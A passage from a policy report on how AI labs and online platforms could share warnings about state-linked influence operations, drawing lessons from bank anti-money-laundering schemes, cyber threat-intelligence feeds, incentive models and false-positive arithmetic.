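Singapore may soon extend a related scheme beyond banks. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes a National Scams List that police have tested with banks. The banks used it to find scam accounts that no victim had reported. The government has proposed a law to support such sharing with online services and telecom companies too. This would be closer to what labs and platforms need than COSMIC is, because the companies would hold different kinds of evidence, though the information would pass through the police.

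### The Netherlands: pooling first, suspicion later

Under both COSMIC and Section 314(b), a bank has to notice something odd before it can warn anyone. A launderer who moves money through accounts at three banks may look normal at each of them. Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) tried to solve this in 2020 by setting up a joint company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). The banks sent it transaction data, its software looked for patterns across all five, and each bank then investigated the alerts about its own customers. TMNL covered only business customers and replaced their names with codes, according to PONT Data & Privacy's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* (2024).

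The government also drafted a bill to give joint monitoring a firmer legal basis and a much wider reach. A government comparison, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring*, shows that the bill would have covered all customers' transactions except private individuals' payments under €100. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2020), objected that the intrusion was out of proportion to the goal. Security Management's *Conceptwetsvoorstel aanpak witwassen komt neer op bancair sleepnet* reported that the authority later called the plan a bank dragnet that could lead to unprecedented mass surveillance. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, was also unusually critical. Pinsent Masons counted 18 additional subparagraphs on personal data in the revised bill, but the authority told parliament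 that its main objections still stood.

Opponents also went to court. *Human Rights in Finance Sues Dutch Central Bank Over AML* (L33tz) describes a foundation's lawsuit accusing the central bank of failing to protect customers' rights. But the decisive factor was the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which allows joint work only on a narrower group of customers. The banks concluded that TMNL's model was incompatible with it and decided to wind the company down in July 2024 (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

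The privacy objection had merit, because nearly all the customers in a pool like this are innocent. But the banks' problem was real too, and using codes instead of names partly protected customers. A narrower pool, limited to customers whom at least one bank already considered high-risk, would have missed some of the hidden patterns but avoided most of the opposition.

### Britain and the new EU rules

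In one of Britain's two systems, the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, police have brought live cases to vetted bank staff since 2015, and the staff search their banks' records. The National Crime Agency has credited the taskforce with over 280 arrests and more than £86 million seized or restrained. Those figures are weak evidence of what happens when banks warn each other, because the police had already chosen the suspects.

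Since January 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has also allowed firms to share information directly with one another. A bank may share information that could help another firm deal with economic crime if that firm asks for it. It may send a warning unprompted only after it has acted against the customer because of concerns about economic crime, for instance by closing the account. The Act removes liability for breach of confidence but leaves data protection law in force.

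The EU's version will apply from July 10, 2027. It allows partnerships among any firms with anti-laundering duties, across sectors and borders, whereas the Dutch bill covered only banks in the Netherlands. But members may share data only on higher-risk customers and on those whose risk they still need to establish. Supervisors must check a partnership before it starts, and each member must make its own assessment before acting on what it receives. Security Management's *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet* reports that the Dutch authority still has concerns and wants proof that the measures work.

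| Design | Trigger for sharing | Who decides | What the customer can do | Published results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Section 314(b) | Reasonable suspicion | Each bank | Little, as the bank need not tell them; a lawsuit faces the safe harbor | Counts of SARs that mention it |
| Singapore's COSMIC | Thresholds that rise in stages | Each bank, within limits MAS sets | Explain before a bank ends the relationship | More reports and closed accounts, without numbers |
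| Dutch TMNL | None; data went in routinely | The banks jointly | Complain to the regulator or sue | Wound down from 2024 |
| UK 2023 Act | A request, or a decision to act against the customer | Each firm | Use data protection rights | Arrests and seizures, for the separate taskforce only |
| EU partnerships | Higher-risk customer, or risk still unclear | Members, after a supervisor's check | Use data protection rights | None before 2027 |

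### What labs and platforms could borrow

COSMIC's stages would suit AI labs well because a lab's evidence often starts out weak. A lab with one odd account could ask a platform whether it recognizes the email address. If the lab then found work reports describing a campaign, it could send the domains and account names. It could reserve a shared watchlist for operators it had already banned. But a platform that receives an address from a lab's threat team will guess that the lab suspects the account, so even the first stage needs a minimum standard of evidence and a rule against closing accounts just because a lab asked about them.

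Starting with a small group also looks better. Section 314(b) has over 7,200 registered members, and fewer than a quarter of them cited it in a suspicious activity report in fiscal 2025. In a group of six, companies can learn how the others handle data and notice when one never replies. However, operators can move to a company outside the group. This would soon matter for influence operations, since the Burke Institute's largest known audience was on Telegram, which might well not join.

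Legal cover has to be explicit and come early. Singapore passed its law before its platform opened, while the Dutch banks built their platform first and lost it when the law went against them. The American case is probably more relevant to AI companies. Banks hesitated to share information about fraud even though FinCEN had listed it in 2020 as a permitted subject, and fraud is at least a crime with a settled definition. Influence operations often break no law, so lawyers at an AI lab could not rely on a regulator to decide that an existing list covers them.

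## What has cyber threat sharing delivered?

Outsiders can't check whether a bank's Section 314(b) warning was right. Warnings about hacking are easier to test because many consist of a web address or file that researchers can examine. Security teams have exchanged such warnings in bulk for years, and researchers have measured how much the resulting lists cover, how late they arrive and how often they are wrong.

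### How a warning travels

Suppose a hospital discovers that several employees typed their passwords into a fake login page. The page's domain is an indicator that other organizations could use, and it can reach them in four main ways.

The hospital can send the domain, typically with a short note about what happened, to its information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body for one sector, such as health care, banking or electricity. The center passes this on to other members, who block the domain or search their own records for it. Members can also ask the hospital questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies can rely on their sector's sharing organization to submit information to the government.

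A second route is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free feed that the US government has run since 2016. The hospital signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects its security equipment. When the hospital uploads the domain, software checks the submission for personal information and sends anything doubtful to a human reviewer. The system then removes the hospital's name and sends the domain to the other participants' machines.

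Commercial vendors mostly find indicators themselves, partly through security products on their customers' networks. A vendor might notice a domain, tie it to a known hacking group and send subscribers the domain with a report on the group. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues found in *A different cup of TI?* (2020) that vendors who do original research charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

Finally, a hospital employee could post the domain in a volunteer group, which would check it and add it to a list that anyone can download.

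### The government feed

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the federal Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) feed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA, protects companies when they share indicators. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives figures for the feed's history, and its indicator counts include suggested defenses.

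| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

One federal agency caused most of the collapse in 2022. It had supplied about 9 million indicators but stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns, according to the inspector general's 2024 audit, which The Record quotes. The audit also blamed the falling participation on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep members who would supply data.

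The recovery also came mostly from one contributor, a private security platform that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the separate collection for federal agencies. The 10.3 million figure adds the collections together, so it double-counts any indicators the platform sent to both. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, not far above the year before.

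AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants. That is about the price of a cheap subscription from a major vendor, though it slightly overstates the cost per recipient because some federal agencies also receive AIS data indirectly.

Participants seem less bothered by the number of indicators than by the difficulty of finding relevant ones. Agency officials told the auditors that organizations struggled to filter the feed by sector, and that some avoided uncategorized data. Security equipment can hold a limited number of indicators, so a power company doesn't want to fill its equipment with threats to retailers. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had already found limited progress on quality during 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing. The agency has since added a score that participants can use to filter out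 weaker indicators.

The auditors also asked 135 participants what they thought of the feed. Only 10 answered, all private organizations. The private participants the auditors interviewed called the feed useful, but the 125 who didn't reply may well be less enthusiastic.

The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is more positive. It concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024 and that agencies generally shared indicators on time. But it mainly assessed whether agencies had followed the law, and agencies can comply without stopping attacks. It also reports that the cybersecurity agency stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024, after deciding that any assumed successes did not justify the technology and staffing costs.

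### What researchers found in the lists

For *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 lists of suspicious internet addresses and 8 lists of malicious files every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The lists came from public sources, commercial sources and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed service where hundreds of companies share threat data.

To estimate how much the lists missed, the researchers used a block of over 16 million internet addresses that were almost entirely unused. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries 25 of them within five minutes is probably scanning the internet for weaknesses.

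| Question | Result for the address lists |
| --- | --- |
| Do lists repeat one another? | 73% of scanning addresses and 88% of password-guessing addresses were on only one list; for the four other kinds of threat, over 97% were |
| How much do they catch? | All nine scanning lists together contained under 2% of the 20.7 million scanners the researchers detected, and about 10% of the larger ones |
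| How late are they? | On most scanning lists, the median address appeared one to three days after the researchers first saw it; on the slowest, almost nine |
| How often are they wrong? | 33 of the 47 lists included addresses that nobody could have connected from at the time; 21 included addresses belonging to popular websites |

The last row gives only a minimum, because the researchers could recognize only obvious mistakes. Some spam lists may also include unreachable addresses on purpose. But the popular websites included GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, and a company that blocked everything on those lists would have blocked its own staff from those sites. Bigger lists weren't reliably faster or more accurate than small ones. Data the researchers collected from most of the same lists in 2016 showed largely the same pattern.

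Paying more doesn't solve the overlap problem. Bouwman and Griffioen's team obtained data from two leading vendors through an organization that subscribed to both. They compared six years of indicators for 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type. The highest overlap was 21%, for the internet addresses of one group. When an indicator did appear in both, the second vendor was on average more than a month behind, though this delay is based on just 44 indicators. Four large free lists shared almost no indicators with either vendor.

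These measurements are several years old, but the 2025 audit of AIS found related problems, including dependence on one source and difficulty identifying relevant information.

### Does low overlap mean poor coverage?

The lists could overlap very little even if each one worked well, because each might cover a different part of the threat.

A customer can't tell from the overlap between two vendors' lists alone how many of a hacking group's addresses the vendors have found. Suppose each vendor lists 1,000 addresses for the same group, and 30 appear on both lists. If each vendor found its addresses at random, the second vendor found 3% of the first one's list, so it probably found about 3% of everything the group uses. The group would then have around 33,000 addresses, and the two vendors together would have missed 94% of them. But if one vendor mostly protects European banks and the other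 mostly protects Asian governments, the group might have only the 1,970 addresses they found between them, and each vendor would have found about half.

Li and colleagues think both explanations play a part. The scanning test supports the pessimistic one, because the lists missed nearly everything the researchers had counted independently. Facebook's list of malicious files supports the other explanation. Almost none of its roughly 944,000 entries appeared on the other lists, and antivirus programs recognized only about 12% of a sample of 80,000 as malicious. That could mean the list was full of mistakes, but it also had many of its files before the main public database did. The researchers suggest that it covered attacks aimed at Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions, which most antivirus customers would never see.

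AI labs and platforms are closer to the Facebook case. They hold different kinds of evidence, so their lists would overlap very little even if both were very good at finding influence operations. A warning is therefore more likely to be new to the recipient, but also harder to confirm from its own records.

### What security teams use

Bouwman and Griffioen's team also interviewed 14 professionals whose organizations bought threat information, 11 in the Netherlands and 3 in Japan. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but their answers help explain why some lists get used and others don't.

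All 14 valued context, meaning information that helps an analyst understand what an alert is about and why it matters. Only three mentioned price. Many preferred small, carefully selected feeds because false alarms waste analysts' time, and they worried much less about what a small feed might miss. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one paid source had "a negative value" because most of its alarms were false. An analyst at a bank said a trusted group emailed so often that the bank filtered the messages and tended to ignore them. The bank was likely to look into messages from another source that wrote only twice a year.

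Vendors also answer questions, which eight of the 14 customers described as an important part of what they bought. Contracts typically allowed about ten questions a year, although one customer said vendors would help beyond the quota if they could. A platform could ask an AI lab similar questions, such as whether it had seen a suspicious network's operators discuss who was paying them.

One bank tested four vendors by asking each separately what it knew about an advanced hacking group that was targeting the bank, then comparing the answers with its own evidence. One vendor knew nothing, one had a wrong theory and two were right. After repeating the exercise a few times, the bank chose those two. Platforms could test labs the same way, using operations they have already investigated.

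The evidence that small trusted groups work better than open feeds comes mostly from interviews like these. Nine of the 14 used information shared within such groups, including ISACs and informal circles. A team leader at an oil and gas company said its sector network quite often had information before the paid vendors did. But quality varies, because people contribute in their spare moments. The bank analyst said a colleague at another bank might send only a few indicators or a short write-up, whereas a vendor sends a polished report. The interviews don't show how often a group's warnings are right, and private exchanges are hard for researchers to measure.

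### A volunteer experiment

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition gave researchers a rare chance to see inside a sharing group. A security specialist at Sophos started it on the chat service Slack in March 2020 to stop criminals from exploiting the pandemic, and within three months it had over 4,000 members. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined openly as researchers and tracked what happened, which they describe in *Helping hands* (2022).

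Most members of the coalition did not contribute data. Its system for submitting indicators had 738 users, of whom 47 submitted anything and 10 supplied 90% of the submissions. Most of the data came from security companies. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the coalition was checking more than 100 million pieces of data a day.

At that volume, the coalition needed automatic checks, so it ran each domain through VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of dozens of security products. If at least ten of them flagged a domain as malicious, the coalition added it to the public blocklist. Volunteers were supposed to review borderline cases by hand, and the system discarded the rest.

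This rule kept mistakes low. When the researchers visited 250 newly listed domains, they found only three legitimate sites, or about 1%, compared with 13% on a rival pandemic blocklist. But the rule also discarded the warnings the coalition was best placed to provide, because ten products won't have flagged a new domain that only one hospital has seen. Just 5% of the domains that members submitted reached the blocklist. Much of the list was ordinary phishing, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of it related to COVID-19.

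The pandemic-related part of the list was much more useful. Other defenders had already acted against 58% of all the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25% of the pandemic-related ones, so most of the pandemic warnings were early enough to help someone. A group that concentrates on one subject may therefore add more than a large general list, provided its checks don't throw out whatever is new.

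Activity also peaked early, about a week and a half after the coalition began. Most of it was over by the time the organizers introduced a tool in June that let all members help check domains, and by July members were posting fewer than ten messages a day. Sophos' *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) explains that unpaid people can't put the work ahead of their jobs and families, so the organizers narrowed their aims to things like a blocklist and a weekly advisory. Volunteers might help with a sudden crisis, such as fakes during an election, but a permanent exchange between labs and platforms would need paid staff.

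### What happened when the legal protection lapsed

CISA 2015 expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has since revived it only for short periods, and the current extension runs until December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

The Congressional Research Service warned in May 2026 that without the law, companies might share less and the market for some security services might collapse. Early signs point to a smaller effect. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which member companies share threat intelligence. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting or expanding their sharing.

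This is one person's impression, but Daniel wants Congress to renew the law and so had no obvious reason to play down the damage, which makes the remark about existing members fairly credible. Companies with contracts, routines and colleagues they trust would also plausibly keep sharing. The inspector general's counts for AIS stop at the end of 2024, so they can't confirm this. A later drop in the counts would also be hard to interpret, because Daniel says the federal agency has been sending fewer alerts for lack of staff and money.

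Legal protection isn't enough to keep organizations sharing. AIS lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, while CISA 2015 was fully in force. The law may matter most when a company's lawyers are deciding whether to start sharing. Most AI labs and platforms have no established exchange on influence operations, so they would be among those Daniel thinks the legal uncertainty discouraged.

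### A malicious file and a political post

A file that steals passwords is harmful wherever it turns up, so two companies can share its fingerprint and both block it without discussing who sent it. Li and colleagues found that lists of file fingerprints only grow, because a malicious file does not later become harmless. The lists do contain mistakes, including a few ordinary Microsoft programs such as the Windows calculator, but anyone can find these by examining the file.

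Internet addresses are less clear-cut. Harmful software may use one of Google's public servers, but huge numbers of ordinary people use the same server, so blocking its address would do far more harm than good.

Whether a political post is state-linked misuse depends almost entirely on who wrote it. If a lab shared the text of the "Data Center Bandwagon" comments about electricity bills and platforms blocked every copy, the platforms would silence real customers along with the fake ones. Evidence of who controls an account, such as a login shared by 20 personas, is the closest equivalent to a malicious file in cyber threat sharing.

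CISA 2015's definition of a cybersecurity threat covers only actions "not protected by the First Amendment", as the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General explains, and concerns harm to information systems. A fake persona arguing about tariffs causes no such harm. Speech has still become an issue in the law's renewal. According to Roll Call, Senator Rand Paul is blocking a long-term extension unless it also bars the government from pressing platforms to restrict what people say.

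Influence operations also have no equivalent of VirusTotal. A company that receives a suspicious file can get dozens of verdicts on it within minutes, but no outside service can examine a platform's login records and decide whether an account is fake. The platform's own investigators have to do that, and they would still have most of the work to do if a lab sent them a list of handles without explaining its suspicions.

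## Why would a company contribute as well as receive?

In the pandemic volunteer coalition, only 47 of the 738 people who could submit indicators did so. Companies have more reason than volunteers to hold back. A lab that warns a platform about an influence operation pays for the investigators' time, takes some legal risk and may embarrass itself by admitting who was using its model. Most of the benefit goes to the platform and its users.

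### Six companies and a shared pool

Suppose six companies pool warnings. Each contribution benefits every other member by 2, and the contributor loses 5 by making it. If all six contribute, each gains 10 from the other five and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. If one member only receives while the other five contribute, it keeps the full 10.

| Other members who contribute | Net gain from contributing | Net gain from only receiving | Net gain if the pool cuts off non-contributors |
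| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A company nets 5 more by only receiving, however many of its partners contribute, so nobody contributes and everybody nets 0, although all six would net 5 if they all contributed. If the pool cuts off members who don't contribute, a company whose five partners all contribute does better by contributing too, because it nets 5 instead of 0. The rule doesn't help a pool get started, though. A company with only two contributing partners loses money by joining them, so at least four companies have to commit at the outset.

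*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) analyzes how a game with this structure changes when the same companies play it repeatedly. In the example, a member that stops contributing gains an extra 5 once, but if the others respond by stopping for good, it loses 5 in every later round. In that case, stopping benefits the company only if it values the next round at less than half of the current one.

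Members can't easily tell who is holding back. A lab that sends two warnings a year may have found two operations or twenty. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient companies can still cooperate if an outside monitor rates them, even when the ratings are sometimes wrong. They can also cooperate without a monitor if they can tell one another whom they suspect of holding back. However, honest members are occasionally punished by mistake. The proof doesn't establish how patient real companies are, and a threat team that may lose its budget next year is probably not very patient.

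### What the economic models add

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. If they share information, part of each company's spending also protects the other. In the simplest version, if each would spend 100 alone and benefits from half of what the other spends, each cuts its spending to about 67 and gets the same protection, because the other's spending supplies the remaining 33.

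This saving is also a risk because each company ignores how its own spending benefits the other, so together they spend less than would be best for them. A platform that came to rely on warnings from labs might similarly cut its own investigators, who are the only people able to check those warnings against login records.

The arrangement also fails if sharing is optional. If one company stops sharing, its partner must return to spending 100. As long as the partner still shares, the company that stopped now benefits from 50 of that instead of 33 and can cut its own spending to 50. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither company will share without some other reward. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% notified an ISAC. That fits the model, but companies may also have kept quiet because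 they were embarrassed or didn't know whom to call.

The proposed remedy is to charge each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully. A lab would then pay if an operation it had known about went on to harm a platform. This works in theory because a hacked company can estimate its losses, but nobody could say how much the forged school emails in Lima cost Facebook, or whether they cost it anything.

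Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more optimistic because they include customers. In their model, when one of two competing companies shares what it knows, customers trust the other's security more and buy more of its product. The sharer risks having its information leak and frighten its own customers. In 2003, for example, the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, after accusing it of passing on information that reached potential competitors.

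The model predicts that companies share more when their products are close substitutes. When one company shares, its rival gains customers and can raise its price, which lets the first company raise its own price too. Part of the companies' benefit therefore comes from customers paying more. Larger companies also share more in the model, because they can spread the benefit over more sales.

These results are more encouraging for sharing among labs than between labs and platforms. ChatGPT is a close substitute for Claude but mostly not for Facebook. If two products don't compete, the price effect disappears, and in this model so does the reason to share. The model also requires customers to care. People may well avoid a shop that loses their card details, but probably few choose a chatbot based on which propagandists its provider has banned.

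Later researchers have mostly added more models. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) counts 12 game-theory studies of threat sharing, which progress from two companies to many companies with a trusted intermediary, and then to networks in which each company chooses whom to share with. The best evidence of what companies do when they have to contribute comes from an alliance of security firms.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum

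Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, which compete for the same customers, formed the Cyber Threat Alliance informally in 2014 and turned it into a nonprofit in 2017. Its members contribute unequally, as in many other sharing groups. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* explains that large companies usually supply most of the intelligence while small ones consume more than they provide, which can cause resentment. The Alliance therefore requires every member to contribute to stay in the group. Members can't pay instead, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone* (2023).

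Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017) reports that, under the original scoring, each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An observable that the Alliance hadn't seen before, such as a web address, earned 5 points, and each piece of context, such as the group behind it or the industry it targeted, earned 10. A new address with three pieces of context was worth 35 points. The Alliance planned to refine the formula as it learned what members found useful. Jenkins, in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*, describes a score that also rewards speed, and explains that the system attaches the sender's name to each contribution, so members have to stand behind what they send.

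Under the 2017 formula, a member could meet its daily minimum with 2,000 bare addresses or about 286 well-described ones. An automated system could easily produce 2,000 addresses a day, and the score didn't depend on whether they were correct or whether anyone used them. A warning about the Burke Institute with one domain and five accounts, each with three pieces of context, would have earned 210 points, only about 2% of the daily minimum.

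Other researchers have tried to score quality directly. Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Free Riding*, point out that members of volume-based systems can simply submit raw, unprocessed data and save themselves the work of cleaning it. They propose four measures:

| Measure | What it rewards | How it might apply to a lab's warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Labels that match a trusted reference | Did the platform find that the accounts were fake? |
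| Relevance | Threats that the recipients care about | Is the operation active on the recipient's service? |
| Utility | The most telling kinds of detail | Does it include a login shared by 20 personas, or only a hashtag? |
| Uniqueness | Information that nobody else has sent | Had the platform already found the network? |

In a test on antivirus companies' labels for malicious files, a quality score could identify poor contributors that counting contributions would miss. But the test relied on a trusted set of files that an expert had already labeled, and no such set exists for influence operations. The scoring system also checks a new file by comparing it with known ones, so it might give a low score to a correct warning about an unfamiliar kind of operation. For labs and platforms, the outcome of the recipient's own investigation would be a better measure of quality, although it comes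 later.

Volume apparently remains a concern inside the Alliance. At its September 2025 summit, Kim and Hur's *Stop the flood* called for scores based on quality and trust instead of quantity, and warned that overemphasizing quantity could make defenses worse.

The minimum probably matters more to small members than to large ones. By 2023 the Alliance was sharing about 11 million observables a month, with an average of three pieces of context each, according to Palo Alto Networks. If all of them were new, they would earn nearly 13 million points a day under the 2017 formula, enough to cover the minimum for almost 1,300 members. The Alliance had 12 contributing members in 2017 and, although it has grown, is still far smaller than that. Unless the formula had changed a great deal, some members must have been sharing far more than the rule required.

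Most of the evidence that the Alliance works comes from its staff and founding members, who want it to look successful. Their most specific example is the WannaCry attack of 2017, when malicious software spread around the world and most experts assumed it traveled by email. On a call between members, every company reported finding no such emails, so they started looking elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks estimates that this cooperation saved each member 24 to 48 hours of analysis. The most useful contribution was the news that members had found nothing, which would have earned no points under a formula that counts addresses.

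The Alliance has at least lasted, and Whitbey (2026) describes a growing membership around the world in *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*. By contrast, the government's automated feed lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024.

### Labs give and platforms receive

Security firms can exchange the same kind of information, since any of them might find a malicious file that the others need. Labs and platforms mostly can't. A lab's warning helps a platform find fake accounts, but the platform doesn't automatically have anything to offer the lab in return.

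Suppose the pool's six members are three labs and three platforms, and each contribution is useful only to companies of the other kind. A lab loses 5 by sending a warning and each platform gains 2, so the group still gains 1 overall. But if the platforms send nothing back, the lab has no gain to offset its loss. Threatening to cut it off won't persuade it to contribute, because the pool contains nothing it wants.

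If the platforms contribute on the same terms, each lab receives 6 and nets 1. The arrangement is fragile because if one platform stops contributing, each lab receives only 4 and has a net loss. Real labs have a little more to gain, since operators use several companies' models and one lab's warning can help another.

Platforms could give labs two things in return. They could send seed accounts, which they already believe are fake, for a lab to trace in its logs. Meta's tip in the "No Bell" case shows how valuable a lead from a platform can be. They could also report outcomes, such as what they removed, how many followers it had and which suspicions turned out to be wrong. Outcomes are less exciting than leads, but sharing them takes much less work because the platform has to record them anyway.

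This also means that labs and platforms shouldn't have the same minimum contribution. *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (Daniel, 2025) advises companies to share what they can produce more effectively than their peers. A lab might share the operators' work reports, and a platform might share the connections between accounts. A platform could be required to report the outcome of a warning within, say, 30 days of receiving it, and a lab to search its logs when a platform sends it a batch of suspicious posts.

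Cutting off members that don't contribute can hurt people outside the pool. If a lab withheld a warning about a campaign to influence an election because a platform was behind on its reports, voters would suffer much of the harm. The pool could instead keep sending urgent warnings to all members and reserve extras, such as written accounts of tactics or the right to ask a lab's investigators questions, for those that contribute.

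Developers of open-weight models would have trouble meeting any minimum contribution requirement, because they can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers. A strict rule would exclude these developers or encourage them to send filler. But some of them also run their own chat services, and companies that rent out access to open models may hold logs. A pool could ask for contributions from whoever operates the service, regardless of who built the model.

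Labs that report abuse may also look worse than labs that stay silent. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations, so a casual reader might conclude that propagandists prefer ChatGPT. A lab that has published none may have no propagandists or may never have looked for them. Naghizadeh and Liu cite studies that found that companies lost market value after announcing security breaches. An abuse report is less damaging than a breach, because the lab has caught someone instead of losing customers' data, but a company may still worry about bad publicity. Private tips avoid most of this problem. If it were standard for labs to publish the same basic figures, such as how many investigations they opened, a silent lab would also stand out.

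### Reasons to share without being paid

Companies send some warnings even though no rule requires it, and the models above understate their reasons for doing so. One reason is that they give away less than it seems. In Palo Alto Networks' *The Challenge of Cybersecurity Frenemies and Collaboration* (2025), Michael Daniel, the Alliance's chief executive, argues that security firms compete on what they do with threat information and that almost none make their money from the raw indicators. His argument applies even more strongly to labs and platforms, which don't sell warnings about propaganda at all.

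The bigger obstacle may be that nobody gets around to sharing. Daniel says it is typically someone's fifth or sixth priority and usually works only when an executive has made it a higher one. In SC Media's *For threat sharing to work, fewer organizations should do it* (2021), he warns against treating it as an occasional side project. Requiring a minimum contribution, even a low one, could help because a threat team could point to the requirement when asking for staff.

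Contributing improves a company's reputation only if others know who contributed. OpenAI and Meta named each other in the "No Bell" case, so both got public credit. The "industry peer" that helped Meta find the Pakistani network got none, though it may have wanted to stay anonymous. If each warning inside a pool carried the sender's name, investigators would get credit from the people whose opinion they probably value most.

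Advance warning takes little effort to provide. Alliance members send one another reports before publishing them, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead. Jenkins counted more than 215 reports shared this way since May 2018, and says members keep them private and don't scoop one another. A lab that is about to publish has already done the investigation, so sharing the draft with platforms takes little more than an email. If the cost of contributing is 1 instead of 5 in the original example, the cut-off rule makes it worthwhile even when only one other member contributes. Recipients can also examine a network before its operators see the published report.

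Companies may also share to avoid being forced to. Naghizadeh and Liu cite a 2006 study by Gordon and others, which found that companies disclosed more about their information security after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting, although the law encouraged this only indirectly. Legal pressure can therefore change behavior without an explicit duty to report. A formal duty is harder to get right. Naghizadeh and Liu also cite a study that found mandatory breach reporting to an authority benefits society only under certain conditions, including low disclosure costs and companies whose security depends heavily on one another's. Heavy fines could also push labs into the defensive over-reporting seen among banks.

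## How often would a shared warning be wrong, and who pays for the error?

A lab that reports defensively would send platforms many warnings about innocent people. Even a careful lab would send some, because state-linked operators are so rare among a chatbot's users that a very accurate detector would still mostly flag other people.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 10,000 work for influence operations. The lab's detector catches 90% of the operators and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 operators and about 120,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 7%.

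The lab sends all 129,000 flags to a platform where, for simplicity, every flagged person has an account. The outcome depends on how the platform's reviewers treat the flags.

| What the platform does | Operators removed | Innocent people removed | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes every flagged account | 9,000 | 120,000 | 7% |
| Checks its own evidence, confirming 80% of operators and 1% of innocent people | 7,200 | 1,200 | 86% |
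| Trusts the tip, confirming 80% of operators and 30% of innocent people | 7,200 | 36,000 | 17% |

The last two rows differ only in how often reviewers wrongly confirm an innocent person. A reviewer who has just read that an account probably belongs to a Russian operation may see late-night posts and a VPN as proof, though they would otherwise have ignored both. A tip should therefore open an inquiry, and the platform should decide based on its own evidence. The platform can measure the problem by mixing some ordinary, unflagged accounts into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers confirm 30 out of 100 of these accounts, they are trusting the tips too much.

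The second check also has to use different evidence from the first. If the lab flagged people for using a VPN and writing in Russian during Moscow office hours, and the platform then looks at login addresses and posting times, it will mostly flag the same innocent people again.

Even in the good outcome, the platform removes 1,200 innocent people and misses 2,800 operators. If each check takes half an hour, the reviewers need about 64,500 hours, a year's work for 32 people.

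Nobody knows how many operators use a given chatbot, and precision depends heavily on that number. With 1,000 operators instead of 10,000, precision after the careful check falls from 86% to about 38%. A lab therefore can't work out its precision from the detector's error rates alone, and someone has to investigate a sample of the flags.

The example shows what could happen if labs automated their warnings. Labs don't currently do this, as far as their reports show. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, which is few enough for investigators to examine by hand.

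### Amazon's million reports

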